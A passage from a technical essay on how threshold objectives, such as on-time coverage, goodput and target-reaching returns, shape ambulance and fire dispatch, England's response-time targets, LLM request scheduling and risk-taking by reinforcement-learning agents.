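The late calls probably got later as well, because the heuristic often doesn't send the closest ambulance when none can arrive in time. This could have affected only about 4% of calls with 19 ambulances, but roughly a third with eight. Both kinds of harm from the previous section therefore appear in Utrecht. Drift towards the threshold seems to be the main harm when ambulances are plentiful, while neglect of calls beyond it matters more when they are scarce.

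An obvious change would be to send the closest ambulance whenever none can arrive on time. This would avoid needlessly long drives to those calls but reduce coverage somewhat, and calls reached on time would still wait longer than necessary.

The simulation exaggerates one part of the problem. Its driving times are fixed and known, which Jagtenberg calls perhaps the biggest simplification in her models. A safety margin would help if traffic were uncertain, but in the simulation an ambulance with an 11-minute drive is certain to arrive on time, so the controller gains nothing by keeping one.

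### The same objective without the damage

Coverage did not cause the same problem when it was used to decide where ambulances should wait. In another part of the thesis, Jagtenberg tests a heuristic that chooses a base for each ambulance that has just finished with a patient. Compared with sending every ambulance back to its own base, the heuristic reduced the share of late arrivals and shifted the whole distribution of response times towards shorter waits. The Dutch region of Flevoland has since added the method to its decision-support software.

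Repositioning can shift the whole distribution, which is the dominance described in the previous section, because moving an idle ambulance to a badly covered district doesn't take it away from a patient who is already waiting. Sending a distant ambulance to a call, however, makes that patient wait longer for the sake of people who have not called yet. The same score can therefore do little harm in one decision and a lot in another, depending on whether maintaining coverage delays help for a current patient.

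For a similar version of Utrecht, Jagtenberg also calculates the best possible dispatches for a planner who knows every future call in advance. The closest-idle rule was late for about 3.5% of calls, the heuristic for 2.6% and this planner for 1.5%. No real controller can have that foresight, but a learned one that predicted calls well might close part of the gap between the heuristic and the planner, perhaps by making other patients wait even longer.

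### Fire engines with uncertain driving times

Fire departments face the same choice, usually with more than one vehicle per call. *Dispatching Fire Trucks under Stochastic Driving Times* (Usanov, van de Ven and van der Mei, 2019) models a practice of the Amsterdam fire department. When a small fire breaks out in the city centre, the department sends two trucks from different stations, because a garbage truck in a narrow street can block either of them. The first to arrive deals with the fire and the other returns to its station.

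The state of the MDP is the number of idle trucks at each station. When a fire starts, the controller chooses two trucks and receives a penalty of P(R > t*), where R is the time until the first truck arrives and t* is the time limit. The average penalty over all fires is the fraction of late arrivals. This is the same threshold reward as before, but driving times are now random, so the penalty is for the risk of being late.

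This uncertainty makes the cut-off less abrupt, as the previous section showed for ambulances. The reward favors leaving some spare time when responding to fires near the limit, but for a fire far beyond it, almost any benefit to future coverage would outweigh a faster response.

Usanov and colleagues found that the optimal policy had about 20% fewer late arrivals on average than sending the two closest trucks, and more than 50% fewer in some test cases. The advantage grew with the number of trucks. A controller that didn't account for two trucks on the same road getting delayed together could perform more than 20% worse.

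These figures match Jagtenberg's on the benefit of looking ahead, but they measure the fraction of late arrivals, so they can't confirm her finding about its drawback. The fire model also makes the worst outcomes milder by assuming that neighbouring regions always have trucks to lend and that no fire waits in a queue.

The paper's review of earlier work describes a rule that sent whichever ambulance least reduced the region's preparedness, a measure of how quickly it could respond to future calls. Later researchers found that this rule had a much longer average response time than sending the closest ambulance, because it ignored how long the current patient would wait. When they balanced preparedness against the current response time, the modified rule beat the closest-first policy. As in Utrecht, planning for future calls helped once the rule also accounted for the current patient's wait.

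### What recent dispatchers optimise

Approximate methods that learn the value of a state have become popular in ambulance research, and *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* credits Maxwell and colleagues with pioneering them. Their controller counted late calls, but more recent systems often have other goals, so not every learned dispatcher has a coverage reward.

The controller in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* chooses which ambulance to send and where to station it afterwards, aiming to minimise the mean response time. Its designers first solved past days of San Francisco emergency calls with every call known in advance, then trained a model to imitate those solutions. At decision time, the model scores the possible assignments and an optimisation step picks the best feasible set.

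The learned policy was tested on two weeks of calls against two versions of current practice. Both versions sent the closest idle ambulance, but one then returned it to a fixed station and the other moved it to the nearest station. With 25 ambulances, the learned policy reduced the mean response time by 13% and 8% at night, and by 7% and 2.5% on busier afternoons. With 50 ambulances, the reductions reached 19% and 28%.

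The paper maps the routes for only one night, when the improvement was clearest in the quieter west and south of the city. The two standard policies drew ambulances towards busy areas, whereas the learned policy left some within reach of quiet areas. This suggests that a controller can plan ahead without neglecting outlying districts. However, the reported gains are in the mean, which can fall while a few patients wait longer. The gains also come from dispatch and stationing together, so they are not directly comparable with the dispatch results from Utrecht.

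Lin, Long and Nguyen (2026), in *Selective Ambulance Dispatch under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty*, address a different decision. For a patient in cardiac arrest, a dispatcher may send two ambulances in case one is delayed. Their system, IDEAL, takes the first ambulance's route as given and asks how much time a second one could plausibly save. It learns from dispatch records how long each stretch of road tends to take and how wrong those estimates can be, and then calculates

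δ = max over c in C of (time of the first route under c − time of the fastest route under c).

Here C is the set of plausible traffic conditions. If δ exceeds a chosen number of seconds, the system sends the second ambulance along the route that looks fastest in the most favourable case. IDEAL's threshold applies to the time that another ambulance might save, not to the response time. A patient who is already facing a long wait still benefits from each minute saved.

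Lin and colleagues worked with the Hong Kong Fire Services Department and replayed 1,160 incidents using live traffic estimates from Google. They measured regret, which is how many seconds later the first ambulance arrived than it would have on the best route they simulated. The table gives the mean regret over all incidents and over the worst 5%.

| Policy | Mean regret (s) | Mean of the worst 5% (s) |
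|---|---|---|
| One ambulance from the assigned region's depot | 59.6 | 324.1 |
| One ambulance, chosen by Google's estimate | 5.2 | 79.8 |
| Two ambulances every time, on Google's routes | 3.4 | 60.9 |
| IDEAL, with 50% more dispatches | 2.5 | 43.3 |
| IDEAL, two ambulances every time | 1.0 | 20.5 |

Once the dispatcher uses live traffic estimates, the averages over all incidents differ by only a few seconds, but the worst cases differ far more. IDEAL did better in those worst cases than the policy that always sent two ambulances on Google's routes, and it used half as many extra ambulances.

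These results call for caution for two reasons. Regret compares routes for the same patient, so a patient in a remote area can wait a very long time and still add nothing to it. The replay also treats each incident separately, so it doesn't count the delay to the next patient when the second ambulance is away, which is the delay that worries a dispatcher concerned with coverage. Lin and colleagues leave the dispatch centre to account for this delay by raising the threshold when few ambulances are available.

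### England's eight-minute standard

The evidence so far comes from simulations, but English ambulance services worked under a real coverage target for years. The national standard required them to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within 8 minutes and 95% within 19 minutes. A paramedic on a motorcycle could meet the 8-minute limit, but the 19-minute limit required a vehicle able to carry the patient.

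Two limits are better than one, since a service that has missed the 8-minute limit still has a reason to arrive within 19 minutes. But an arrival after 9 minutes counted the same as one after 18, and patients in the slowest 5% of responses could wait any length of time without affecting compliance.

The 8-minute standard encouraged some wasteful practices. Because the clock started early in the call, dispatchers often sent an ambulance before they knew what was wrong with the patient. They sometimes sent several vehicles to one call and cancelled all but the first to arrive. They also sent cars and motorcycles that could stop the clock but could not take anyone to hospital. When NHS England announced its reform in 2017, it said that one in four patients who needed hospital treatment, more than a million people a year, were still waiting for a vehicle that could take them there after the service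 had met its target.

The reform replaced the percentage targets with limits on the mean and 90th percentile response times. For the most urgent category, which covers immediate threats to life such as cardiac arrest, the mean should be no more than 7 minutes and the 90th percentile no more than 15. For the next category, which includes most strokes and heart attacks, the limits are 18 and 40 minutes. In all categories below the most urgent, if the patient goes to hospital by ambulance, the clock now stops only when the vehicle that will carry them arrives.

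The mean is a bigger change than a 40-minute limit on the 90th percentile, because every extra minute any patient waits raises the mean. The percentile limit is another coverage target with a later threshold. It requires reaching 90% of patients within 40 minutes, but doesn't depend on how long the slowest tenth wait.

Researchers at the University of Sheffield evaluated the changes in two phases. In the first, call handlers had more time, eventually up to four minutes, to work out what was wrong before the clock started, except on the most critical calls. This was the controlled phase, comparing services that had adopted the longer triage with services that had not. In the second, three services tried the new call categories. NHS England said the trials covered more than 14 million calls and raised no safety concerns.

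The evaluation supports weaker conclusions than that total might suggest. Its controlled comparison tested longer triage, so it gives little evidence about the effect of replacing a threshold with a mean. The researchers say they cannot judge whether the new categories are better or worse than the old ones. Regrouping the calls also makes it difficult to compare results over time, because the most urgent category contains different patients before and after the reform.

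In the year to March 2025, the mean response time for the second category was about 35 minutes, nearly twice the 18-minute standard. This shows that a better measure cannot make up for a shortage of ambulances. We can't tell from it whether patients would have waited longer under the old target, because demand, staffing and long delays in handing patients over at hospitals also affect response times.

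English services responded to their targets by changing which vehicles they sent and how early they sent them. The Utrecht controller had only one kind of ambulance and could not control the timing, so it could raise its score only by choosing a different ambulance. A learned controller could adopt the English practices if its options included them. For example, if its fleet included motorcycles and it were rewarded when the first vehicle arrived within eight minutes, it would be rewarded for sending a motorcycle that arrived in time, even if the patient needed a stretcher.

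According to Jagtenberg, human dispatchers almost always send the closest idle ambulance unless the patient needs a special vehicle. They therefore seldom pass over the closest ambulance when a call is already going to be late. In 2014, Dutch services reached 93.4% of their most urgent calls within the 15-minute limit, with a mean response time of 6 minutes and 41 seconds. Sending the closest ambulance keeps most waits far shorter than the target, but a controller rewarded only for meeting the target would get no extra reward for doing so.

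## What happens when computer services count only requests finished on time?

A score that counts only on-time requests creates an incentive for a computer service to leave late requests unanswered, an option an ambulance dispatcher does not have.

### Goodput and the overdue request

The usual count is called goodput, the number of requests per second that meet the service level objective (SLO), a stated limit that is usually on delay. Services that run large language models often have two limits. One applies to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, and the other to the complete answer. *When Does Decomposition Help?* (2026) uses the formula

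goodput = (1/W) × the sum of 1{F_r ≤ S_F and E_r ≤ S_E} over all successful requests r.

Here W is the length of the measurement period in seconds, F_r is the time to the first token, E_r is the time to the end of the answer, and S_F and S_E are the limits.

Goodput is coverage multiplied by the arrival rate. If users send ten requests a second and 85% get answers within both limits, goodput is 8.5 requests a second. The schedule with the highest goodput therefore has the highest coverage, as long as coverage includes the requests the service refused.

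Finishing a request that has already missed its deadline adds nothing to goodput. Suppose a single processor handles one request at a time. Request A has already missed its deadline and needs 4 more seconds of work. Request B needs 3 seconds and is due in 5 seconds, and request C needs 3 seconds and is due in 8 seconds.

| Schedule | A finishes | B finishes | C finishes | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
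| A, B, C | 4 s | 7 s | 10 s | 0 |
| Drop A, then B, C | never | 3 s | 6 s | 2 |
| B, C, A | 10 s | 3 s | 6 s | 2 |

Dropping A lets B and C finish on time. Moving A to the back of the queue does too, and A's user still gets an answer, though late. But both schedules have the same goodput, so maximising goodput does not favour the second. Moving A to the back also helps only if there is a gap in the work. If a new three-second request arrives every three seconds, the scheduler can keep serving new requests on time and never return to A.

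Schedulers can also put off requests that aren't yet late if they need a lot of work. *Cascade* (2026) reports that a scheduler called QoServe met more service-level objectives (SLOs) by giving requests with long inputs lower priority than those with short inputs. *VelServe* (2026) tested a load at which no ordering could serve every long prompt. Under that load, the schedulers designed around SLOs let some of the longest prompts time out. vLLM, a widely used serving program that normally takes requests in order of arrival, avoided time-outs only by making every class of request wait.

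Favouring short requests doesn't have to harm long ones this much. In *Scheduling the Unschedulable*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a client that schedules requests to a language model without access to the model's internals. Compared with first-come, first-served, giving short requests priority cut their 90th-percentile latency by 27% but added a 116% overhead for long requests. Alternating between the two classes cut short requests' latency by 32%, with an overhead of only 17% for long ones.

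### Giving credit for late answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in the first version of *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*, argue that maximising goodput often leads a service to abandon late requests, and that users would rather wait than get no answer. They also criticise limits on the time between tokens, because a service can meet such a limit by holding back finished tokens and releasing them evenly. When Wang, Li and colleagues tried this, the longest gaps shrank, but users spent just as long waiting for something to read.

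Their alternative sets a deadline for each token based on how fast the user reads. Someone who reads ten tokens a second needs the fiftieth token by the fifth second. If it arrives in the seventh, the user has been idle for 2 seconds. The idle time for a request, l, is the largest such delay over all its tokens, and the benefit of the request is

n − α × f(l),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, f turns idle time into a penalty, and α sets the weight of that penalty. Adding up the benefits and dividing by the length of the measurement period gives what they call smooth goodput.

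Suppose that f(l) is the idle time in seconds and α is 5, the value in the paper's experiments. A 200-token answer with 4 seconds of idle time has a benefit of 180, whereas ordinary goodput would give it no credit. The benefit falls to zero at 40 seconds and is negative beyond that. If an abandoned request scores zero, dropping the slowest requests would again raise the total. Smooth goodput must therefore either cap the penalty for idle time or penalize requests that the service never finishes.

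Wang and colleagues measured vLLM running a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor (GPU), with simulated chatbot traffic of up to nine requests a second. Throughput rose with the request rate until the system was full and then levelled off, while waits for the first token grew sharply. Smooth goodput rose at first but then fell, so it reflected the longer waits, while throughput did not. The experiments didn't include a scheduler that abandons requests or one that maximises smooth goodput, so the argument about abandonment is based on the formula.

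### Dividing by average latency

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SLO-Aware Scheduling for Large Language Model Inferences*, share the concern about abandonment and propose a different remedy. Their scheduler maximises

n / L,

where n is the number of requests that meet their SLOs and L is the total latency of all requests, including time in the queue. This is equivalent to dividing the on-time fraction by the average latency. Each second that a late request waits now lowers the score.

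The ratio of on-time requests to total latency doesn't protect the slowest requests. Huang and colleagues give an example with three requests, one of which cannot meet its time limit. Giving that request high priority makes another one late, so only one finishes on time, with a total latency of 2.7 seconds. Delaying it lets the other two finish on time but raises the total latency to 2.9 seconds. The ratio rises from 0.37 to 0.69 (the paper prints 0.74), even though the request that cannot meet its limit waits longer.

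If the score is the number of on-time requests, n, divided by total latency, L, finishing one more request on time improves it as long as total latency rises by less than L/n. With ten requests, eight of them on time, and a total latency of 100 seconds, that limit is 12.5 seconds, and the extra waiting could all fall on the slowest request. If the service is busier, with only five requests on time and a total latency of 300 seconds, the limit rises to 60 seconds, so the score gives less protection against long waits as queues grow.

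Minimising average latency also tends to put long requests last. Serving a 1-second job before a 10-second job gives a total latency of 12 seconds, while the reverse order gives 21. The ratio is also a reliable measure only if the service answers every request. In the earlier queue, with latency measured from the present, serving A last gives 2/19, but dropping A and leaving it out of the total gives 2/9. The scheduler of Huang and colleagues reorders requests without dropping them, so it cannot raise the ratio this way.

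In tests by Huang and colleagues, the scheduler increased the on-time fraction by up to five times and reduced average latency by up to 31.6% compared with the serving programs vLLM and LMDeploy. It sometimes worsened one of these measures to improve the ratio. They report the ratio, the on-time fraction and the average latency, but no high latency percentiles, so we can't tell from the results what happened to the slowest requests.

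### When dropping requests helps

Some answers are worthless if they arrive late. When an animated avatar copies a person's movements on live video, for example, a frame that arrives after its moment has passed is useless. In *PARD*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system for such applications that deliberately drops some requests early.

Each request passes through a chain of up to five models and must finish within 400 to 600 milliseconds. Earlier systems dropped a request only when it had run out of time or the next model was certain to make it late. In tests of this approach, between 57% and 97% of the drops came in the second half of the chain, after the request had used a lot of GPU time. PARD instead adds the time already spent to the expected time at the remaining models, and drops the request if the total exceeds the limit.

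PARD also reorders the queue. When requests arrive faster than a model can process them, it serves those with the most time left first, because they have the best chance of getting through the rest of the chain. At quieter times, it serves those with the least time left first.

Zhao and colleagues tested PARD on 64 GPUs with request patterns from Wikipedia, Twitter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Goodput was 16% to 176% higher than with two earlier systems, Nexus and an adapted version of Clipper, and the drop rate was 1.6 to 17 times lower. The drop rate includes requests that finished late, so PARD reduced total failures rather than replacing late answers with refusals. A system that never dropped requests had the lowest goodput, and its late requests gave it a drop rate up to 35 times PARD's. Dropping a few requests early prevented a queue that would have made many more late.

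Whether users benefit depends on what a late answer is worth to them. In the three-request queue, suppose an on-time answer is worth 1 and a late one is worth v. Serving the requests in order is worth 3v, dropping A is worth 2, and serving A last is worth 2 + v. Dropping A is better than serving in order if v is below two-thirds. Serving A last is better than dropping it if a late answer has any value.

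For the avatar, v is about zero, but for a programmer waiting for code it may be close to one. The service should then normally postpone the programmer's request until it has spare capacity. Dropping the request can still be reasonable if the overload will last so long that A would never reach the front of the queue, or if a quick refusal lets the programmer try another service.

Zhao and colleagues also applied early dropping to a system that looks up documents before answering a question, with a limit of 5 seconds for the first token. The drop rate was 22% lower than when the system dropped requests only after they exceeded the limit, but the system still dropped 17% of requests. Many of the users who made those requests would probably have preferred an answer that began after 6 seconds to none.

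A scheduler can also limit the effect of late requests without dropping them. In *EdgeServing* (2026), Cao, Li and colleagues give each request an urgency that grows exponentially with its waiting time but stops growing once the wait reaches about 3.3 times the limit. They reason that no decision can rescue a request that late, and that giving it ever more weight would make the scheduler neglect the other queues.

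Engineers designed all of these scheduling rules by hand rather than training a policy on rewards. PARD and EdgeServing use measured running times, while Huang and colleagues fit a model to predict latency and then search for a good order by making random changes to it. A reinforcement learner that could drop requests and was rewarded for goodput would have the same incentive to abandon late ones, but these experiments don't test whether it would learn to do so.

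### Percentiles that leave out dropped requests

Dropping requests can also make the measured tail look better than it is. Suppose that 95 of 100 requests take 1 second and five take 60 seconds. The 99th percentile is 60 seconds. If the service drops the five slow requests and calculates the percentile from the other 95, the 99th percentile falls to 1 second, although five users now get no answer. Recording each dropped request as having an infinite response time avoids this mistake and makes the 99th percentile infinite.

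Yuan and colleagues warn that a low 95th percentile combined with a low completion rate means the system has sacrificed work. In one of their simulations, a client with no information about answer length completed 97% of requests, with a 95th percentile of 49.9 seconds among those completed. With rough length estimates, the 95th percentile was slightly better, at 47.4 seconds, but the client completed only 89% of requests. Goodput was about the same in both.

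In *DART-Q*, Bhave, Choudhury and Basu (2026) avoid this confusion by counting dropped and late jobs separately. They simulate the processor that computes error corrections for a quantum computer. Each job takes 20 microseconds and must finish within 100 microseconds of arriving. When the queue reaches a set length, the system drops new arrivals. The table gives results under heavy overload, with late jobs recalculated as a share of all arrivals.

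| Maximum queue | Dropped | Late | On time | 99th percentile of accepted jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 jobs | 35.92% | 61.42% | 2.66% | 0.220 ms |
| 80 jobs | 21.92% | 75.72% | 2.36% | 1.62 ms |
| 320 jobs | 0% | 97.64% | 2.36% | 3.861 ms |

With the shortest queue, the 99th percentile is almost 18 times better than with the longest, but the share of jobs finished on time is nearly the same. A late correction is useless here, so dropping it does no extra harm. In a chat service with the same numbers, more than a third of users would get no answer. Adding a second processor had a much larger effect, cutting the share of late jobs from 97.64% to 0.98% with no jobs dropped.

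Slow requests can disappear from the statistics in other ways. Cao and colleagues calculate their violation rate from completed tasks only, so a task still waiting in the queue doesn't count. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) warns about load tests that send each new request only after the previous one has finished. An overloaded system then receives less work, so its tail latency looks better than it should. Sending requests at a rate that doesn't depend on the system's speed avoids the problem.

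### Scheduling for the tail itself

Queueing theorists have studied how to make very long response times as rare as possible when the service must finish every job. In the standard model, jobs arrive at random at a single server that can keep up on average. The aim is to minimise P(T > t), the chance that a response time T exceeds t, for very large t.

The best order depends on how variable the job sizes are. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, a few jobs are enormous, and the scheduler should stop them from blocking everyone else. Sharing the processor equally among all waiting jobs does this as well as any policy can in the limit. If the distribution is light-tailed, very large jobs are exponentially rare, and first-come, first-served already does well, with

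P(T > t) ≈ C × e^(−γt)

for large t. No policy can make the tail shrink at a faster rate than γ, but a better policy can reduce the constant C. Lowering C by 20% means that 20% fewer jobs exceed any sufficiently long time.

Boost, a recent family of scheduling policies, treats short jobs as if they had arrived earlier than they did. Suppose a short job gets a boost of 5 seconds and a long one gets none. A short job that arrives 3 seconds after a long one goes ahead of it, but one that arrives 6 seconds after goes behind. The long job may wait for a few short ones, but later arrivals cannot keep overtaking it forever.

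The best version of Boost needs to know how long each job will take, but a language-model service usually doesn't have that information. *A Gittins Policy for Optimizing Tail Latency* (Harlev, Yu and Scully, 2025) solves the problem for unknown job sizes by adapting the Gittins index, a classic rule for dividing effort among uncertain projects. The rule scores each project on what the work so far has revealed about it, and always continues with the one with the best score. For example, if jobs take either 1 or 10 seconds, one that is still running after 2 seconds must be long, so the scheduler can give it a smaller boost.

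The usual Gittins rule discounts rewards more the later they come. Harlev and colleagues use a negative discount rate, which makes the penalty for an unfinished job grow exponentially with time. If the growth rate γ is 0.1 per second, another second of delay adds about 55 times as much penalty for a job that has been in the system for 50 seconds as for one that has been there for 10.

Harlev and colleagues prove that this policy achieves the smallest possible C for light-tailed jobs of unknown size, so the policy is derived rather than learned. In simulations, it had a better tail than first-come, first-served, and the improvement was larger when job sizes varied more. The theory concerns extremely long response times, but the researchers note that aiming for all large values of t also tends to work well for a specific deadline.

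The proof assumes that the scheduler can pause and resume a job without losing progress, and that work arrives more slowly than the server can complete it. If work keeps arriving faster, the queue grows without limit no matter what order the server runs jobs in, and the operator has to add capacity or reject some requests.

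## How does an agent act when only reaching a target total counts?

An agent judged only on whether its total reaches a target takes safe actions when they are enough to reach it and gambles otherwise. Once the target is out of reach, the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another. Unlike the dispatchers and schedulers described so far, this agent faces one threshold per run. It maximises P(G ≥ c), where G is its return and c is the target. A driver with a plane to catch has this objective, since arriving an hour after take-off is no worse than arriving a minute after it.

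### Keeping track of what is still needed

In a two-step game from Xu and Mannor's *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, such an agent has to remember its running total. The first step adds 1 to the total or subtracts 1, with equal probability, regardless of what the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between action a, which adds nothing, and action b, which adds 1 or subtracts 2, also with equal probability. The agent succeeds if its final total is at least 0.

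Always choosing *a* or always choosing *b* succeeds half the time. An agent that knows its running total can succeed 75% of the time by choosing *a* after a gain, which makes success certain, and *b* after a loss, which gives it an even chance. The ordinary state is the same after a gain and after a loss.

The success rate doesn't show that this improvement lowers the average total and makes the worst runs worse. An agent that always chooses action a averages 0 and never finishes below −1. The agent that succeeds 75% of the time averages −0.25 and finishes a quarter of its runs on −3.

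Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, give a similar example with costs and a spending limit, in which the best action depends on how much the agent has already spent. They note that this may seem odd, because a lower cost is always at least as good.

The earlier remedy for the driver, adding the remaining target to the state, works here too. Let V(s, c) be the highest achievable probability of collecting at least c more, starting from state s. If an action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the agent then needs c − r, so

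V(s, c) = max over actions of E[V(s′, c − r)].

At the end of the run, V is 1 if c ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. The pair (s, c) is the state of a new MDP in which the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful run. The expected return in this MDP is the probability of success in the original task, so standard algorithms apply. Xu and Mannor prove that the agent needs to know only s, c and the number of steps left, and that choosing actions at random cannot improve its chances.

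Farhi rediscovered this construction in 2025, 14 years after Xu and Mannor, and combined it with Q-learning. After each step, the algorithm subtracts the reward from the remaining target and then makes the usual Q-learning update with the new target. The run can stop once the remaining target reaches zero if rewards are never negative, but if losses are possible, the agent has to continue because it could fall back below the target.

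Farhi's update also multiplies the estimate for the next state by a discount factor, 0.99 in the experiments, so the estimate is no longer the probability of success. In a driving task, an on-time arrival after n stretches of road counts as 0.99^n, which biases the algorithm towards routes with fewer stretches. It would choose a route of 8 stretches that is on time 99% of the time, scored at 0.914, over one of 10 stretches that is always on time, scored at 0.904. Setting the factor to 1 removes this bias. If the return itself is discounted by γ, the correct remaining target is (c − r)/γ, with no factor in front of the next estimate.

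### Coasting, gambling and indifference

Suppose that one step remains. A safe action yields 1, while a risky one yields 2 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. Their expected returns are 1 and

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.8.

An agent that maximises expected return would always play safe. The table shows what an agent with a target would do.

| Return still needed | Success if safe | Success if risky | Choice |
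|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | 0% | 0% | Either |
| More than 1, up to 2 | 0% | 10% | Risky |
| More than −10, up to 1 | 100% | 10% | Safe |
| −10 or less | 100% | 100% | Either |

If an agent needs 2 to reach the target, it gambles, and it would still gamble if the possible loss were 10,000. If it needs 1, it plays safe, but only to make sure it reaches the target. It would have no reason to prefer a third action that yielded 5 for certain over the safe one. This is coasting, and in the bottom row, even losing 10 may not affect whether the agent reaches the target.

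A single run can include all three behaviours. Suppose the agent needs 3 more and has two steps left. Its best chance of reaching the target is 10%, and one way to get that chance is to take the risky action first. If that succeeds, the agent needs only 1 more and takes the safe action. If it fails, the agent needs 13 from one step, which is impossible, so both actions have a value of zero.

After a loss, the agent's next action depends on how the program breaks ties. If it takes the safe action, its average return over the two steps is −7.8 and its worst total is −9. If it takes the risky action again, the average is about −16.6 and the worst total is −20. Both versions succeed 10% of the time, so training on success alone does not favor either one.

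The agent gambles in this example because two steps are too few to reach 3 by playing safe. With three steps left, it could play safe every time and be certain of reaching 3.

Dubins and Savage studied this kind of problem in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). Imagine a gambler who has $50, needs $100 and can only bet on red at an American roulette wheel, which wins 18 times in 38. Staking the whole $50 at once succeeds with a probability of 47.4%. Betting $1 at a time until the money reaches $100 or runs out succeeds with a probability of

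1 / (1 + (20/18)^50) ≈ 0.5%.

When the odds are against the gambler in a game of this kind, the best strategy is bold play, which means always staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. Each dollar staked loses about five cents on average, and a gambler who makes small bets stakes far more dollars in total before the game ends.

When the odds favour the gambler, though, small bets are more likely to reach the target. If red won 20 times in 38, betting $1 at a time would reach $100 with a probability of 99.5%, against 52.6% for the single large bet. The gambler cannot lose more than the original $50. Bold play is more dangerous for an agent whose actions can cause losses without such a limit.

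### Drivers who want to arrive on time

Transport researchers call the driver's version the stochastic on-time arrival problem. The state is the current junction, i, and the time left, t. If the road to the next junction, j, takes a random time w, the recursion becomes

V(i, t) = max over j of E[V(j, t − w)],

with V equal to 1 at the destination as long as t is not negative.

A driver may pass the same junction twice, so it isn't obvious which value to calculate first. Flajolet, Blandin and Jaillet (2014), in *Robust Adaptive Routing Under Uncertainty*, describe a solution that they credit to Samaranayake and colleagues. Every road takes at least a minimum time, δ, to drive, so the value with t minutes left depends only on values with at most t − δ minutes left. The algorithm can therefore calculate the values for budgets up to δ, then up to 2δ, and so on up to the full budget.

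The best plan can include turning back. In an example from Flajolet and colleagues, a driver should set off towards an intermediate junction but return to the start if the first road turns out to be slow. Their driver minimises expected lateness, but they note that the same can happen when the aim is to maximise the chance of being on time.

*Maximizing the Probability of Arriving on Time* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2017) proposed a Q-learning method for this problem before Farhi used the problem to test R2L. Farhi's main example is a grid of 25 junctions with random travel times. Starting from the corner opposite the destination, the learned policy succeeded less than half the time with a budget of 20 time units or less, but almost always with 23 or more. A driver may therefore have to take risks with one budget but not with a slightly larger one.

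At the central junction, the policy turns one way with less than about 17 units left and another way with more. Farhi interprets this as a switch from a shorter, riskier route to a longer, more reliable one. However, the centre is only four stretches from the destination, and a driver six stretches away was almost certain to succeed with 18 units. Both directions probably succeed nearly every time with about 17 units left, so the switch may only reflect small errors in the estimates. Farhi leaves a comparison with existing routing methods to future work.

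### After the deadline has passed

A driver who has missed the deadline has a success probability of zero on every road, and therefore no reason to hurry. Flajolet and colleagues examine this by letting the reward be any function f of the time left on arrival, which is negative if the driver is late. Their first theorem describes what happens once the driver has used up enough time:

| Objective | When the driver is late |
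|---|---|
| Maximise the chance of arriving on time | The route with the shortest mean time is optimal, but so is any other |
| Minimise expected lateness | Every optimal policy takes the route with the shortest mean time |
| Minimise expected squared lateness | The same, but guaranteed only once the driver is late enough |

Once a driver is late, all routes score the same under the on-time objective, so a navigation system can add a rule to take the route that is quickest on average without reducing anyone's chance of arriving on time. Farhi's routing algorithm ends the run when the time budget reaches zero, so it learns nothing about what a late driver should do. A real system would need a separate rule for that driver.

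An agent that breaks ties sensibly can still take desperate gambles before the deadline. Suppose 13 minutes remain. One road always takes 14 minutes, and another takes 12 minutes with a probability of 5% and 60 minutes otherwise. An agent that maximizes its chance of arriving on time takes the second road, which averages 57.6 minutes, because it has a 5% chance of being on time and the first has none. The tie-breaking rule doesn't apply because these chances differ.

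When there is time to spare, the same objective can protect against the worst outcomes. In the earlier choice between the 18-minute side streets and the motorway, suppose the driver has 20 minutes left and the motorway takes 12 minutes on nine days out of ten and 40 on the tenth. The motorway is faster on average, at 14.8 minutes, but it makes the driver late one day in ten. A driver who is rewarded only for arriving on time therefore takes the side streets, which also have the shorter worst case.

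Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, object to rewarding a controller for finishing as soon as possible when the task is only to meet a deadline. They show that the two aims call for different sets of policies. Under their definitions, each action has only one possible result, so the fastest policy always meets the deadline if any policy can. When travel times are random, as in the motorway example, the policy that is fastest on average can miss a deadline that another policy would meet.

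### How hard it is to find the best policy

An algorithm can find the policy with the highest expected return in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Reaching a target is harder. Xu and Mannor consider an MDP with a fixed number of steps, finitely many states, actions and possible rewards, and known probabilities. Given a target V and a probability α, they ask whether any policy satisfies

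P(G ≥ V) ≥ α.

They prove that this question is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. The result holds whether the policy can use only the current state and time, the running total as well, or the whole history, and whether or not it can choose actions at random.

The proof turns the knapsack problem into an MDP. Each item i has a value v_i and a weight w_i, and the question is whether some selection is worth at least V and weighs at most W. The agent considers the items one at a time. Taking item i earns v_i, but the agent survives only with probability 2^(−w_i), and otherwise receives a penalty large enough to rule out success. It survives a whole selection of total weight w with probability 2^(−w), so it can reach V with probability at least 2^(−W) exactly when a suitable selection exists.

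In this argument, the MDP's description stays small for heavy items only if it may use exponents, because the fraction 2^(−w) takes about w binary digits to write out in full. Haase and Kiefer write probabilities as ordinary fractions and still reach a stronger conclusion. They prove that, for non-negative whole-number costs and a single budget, the problem is PSPACE-complete when the process cannot return to an earlier state. PSPACE contains NP and is widely believed to be larger.

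If states can repeat and the goal can combine several limits, such as keeping a cost between two bounds, the problem is EXP-complete, so some cases must take exponential time. Haase and Kiefer leave open whether the problem is as hard when states can repeat but the goal is a single budget limit. Even checking whether a fixed plan will stay within budget with a given probability is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

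These results are less of an obstacle in practice because the difficulty comes from large or very precise numbers. For whole-number rewards of size at most K, Xu and Mannor's algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of steps, states and actions and in K itself. If a driver has a budget of half an hour, adding the remaining time to the state multiplies the number of states by about 30 when time is measured in whole minutes, but by about 1.8 million when it is measured in milliseconds.

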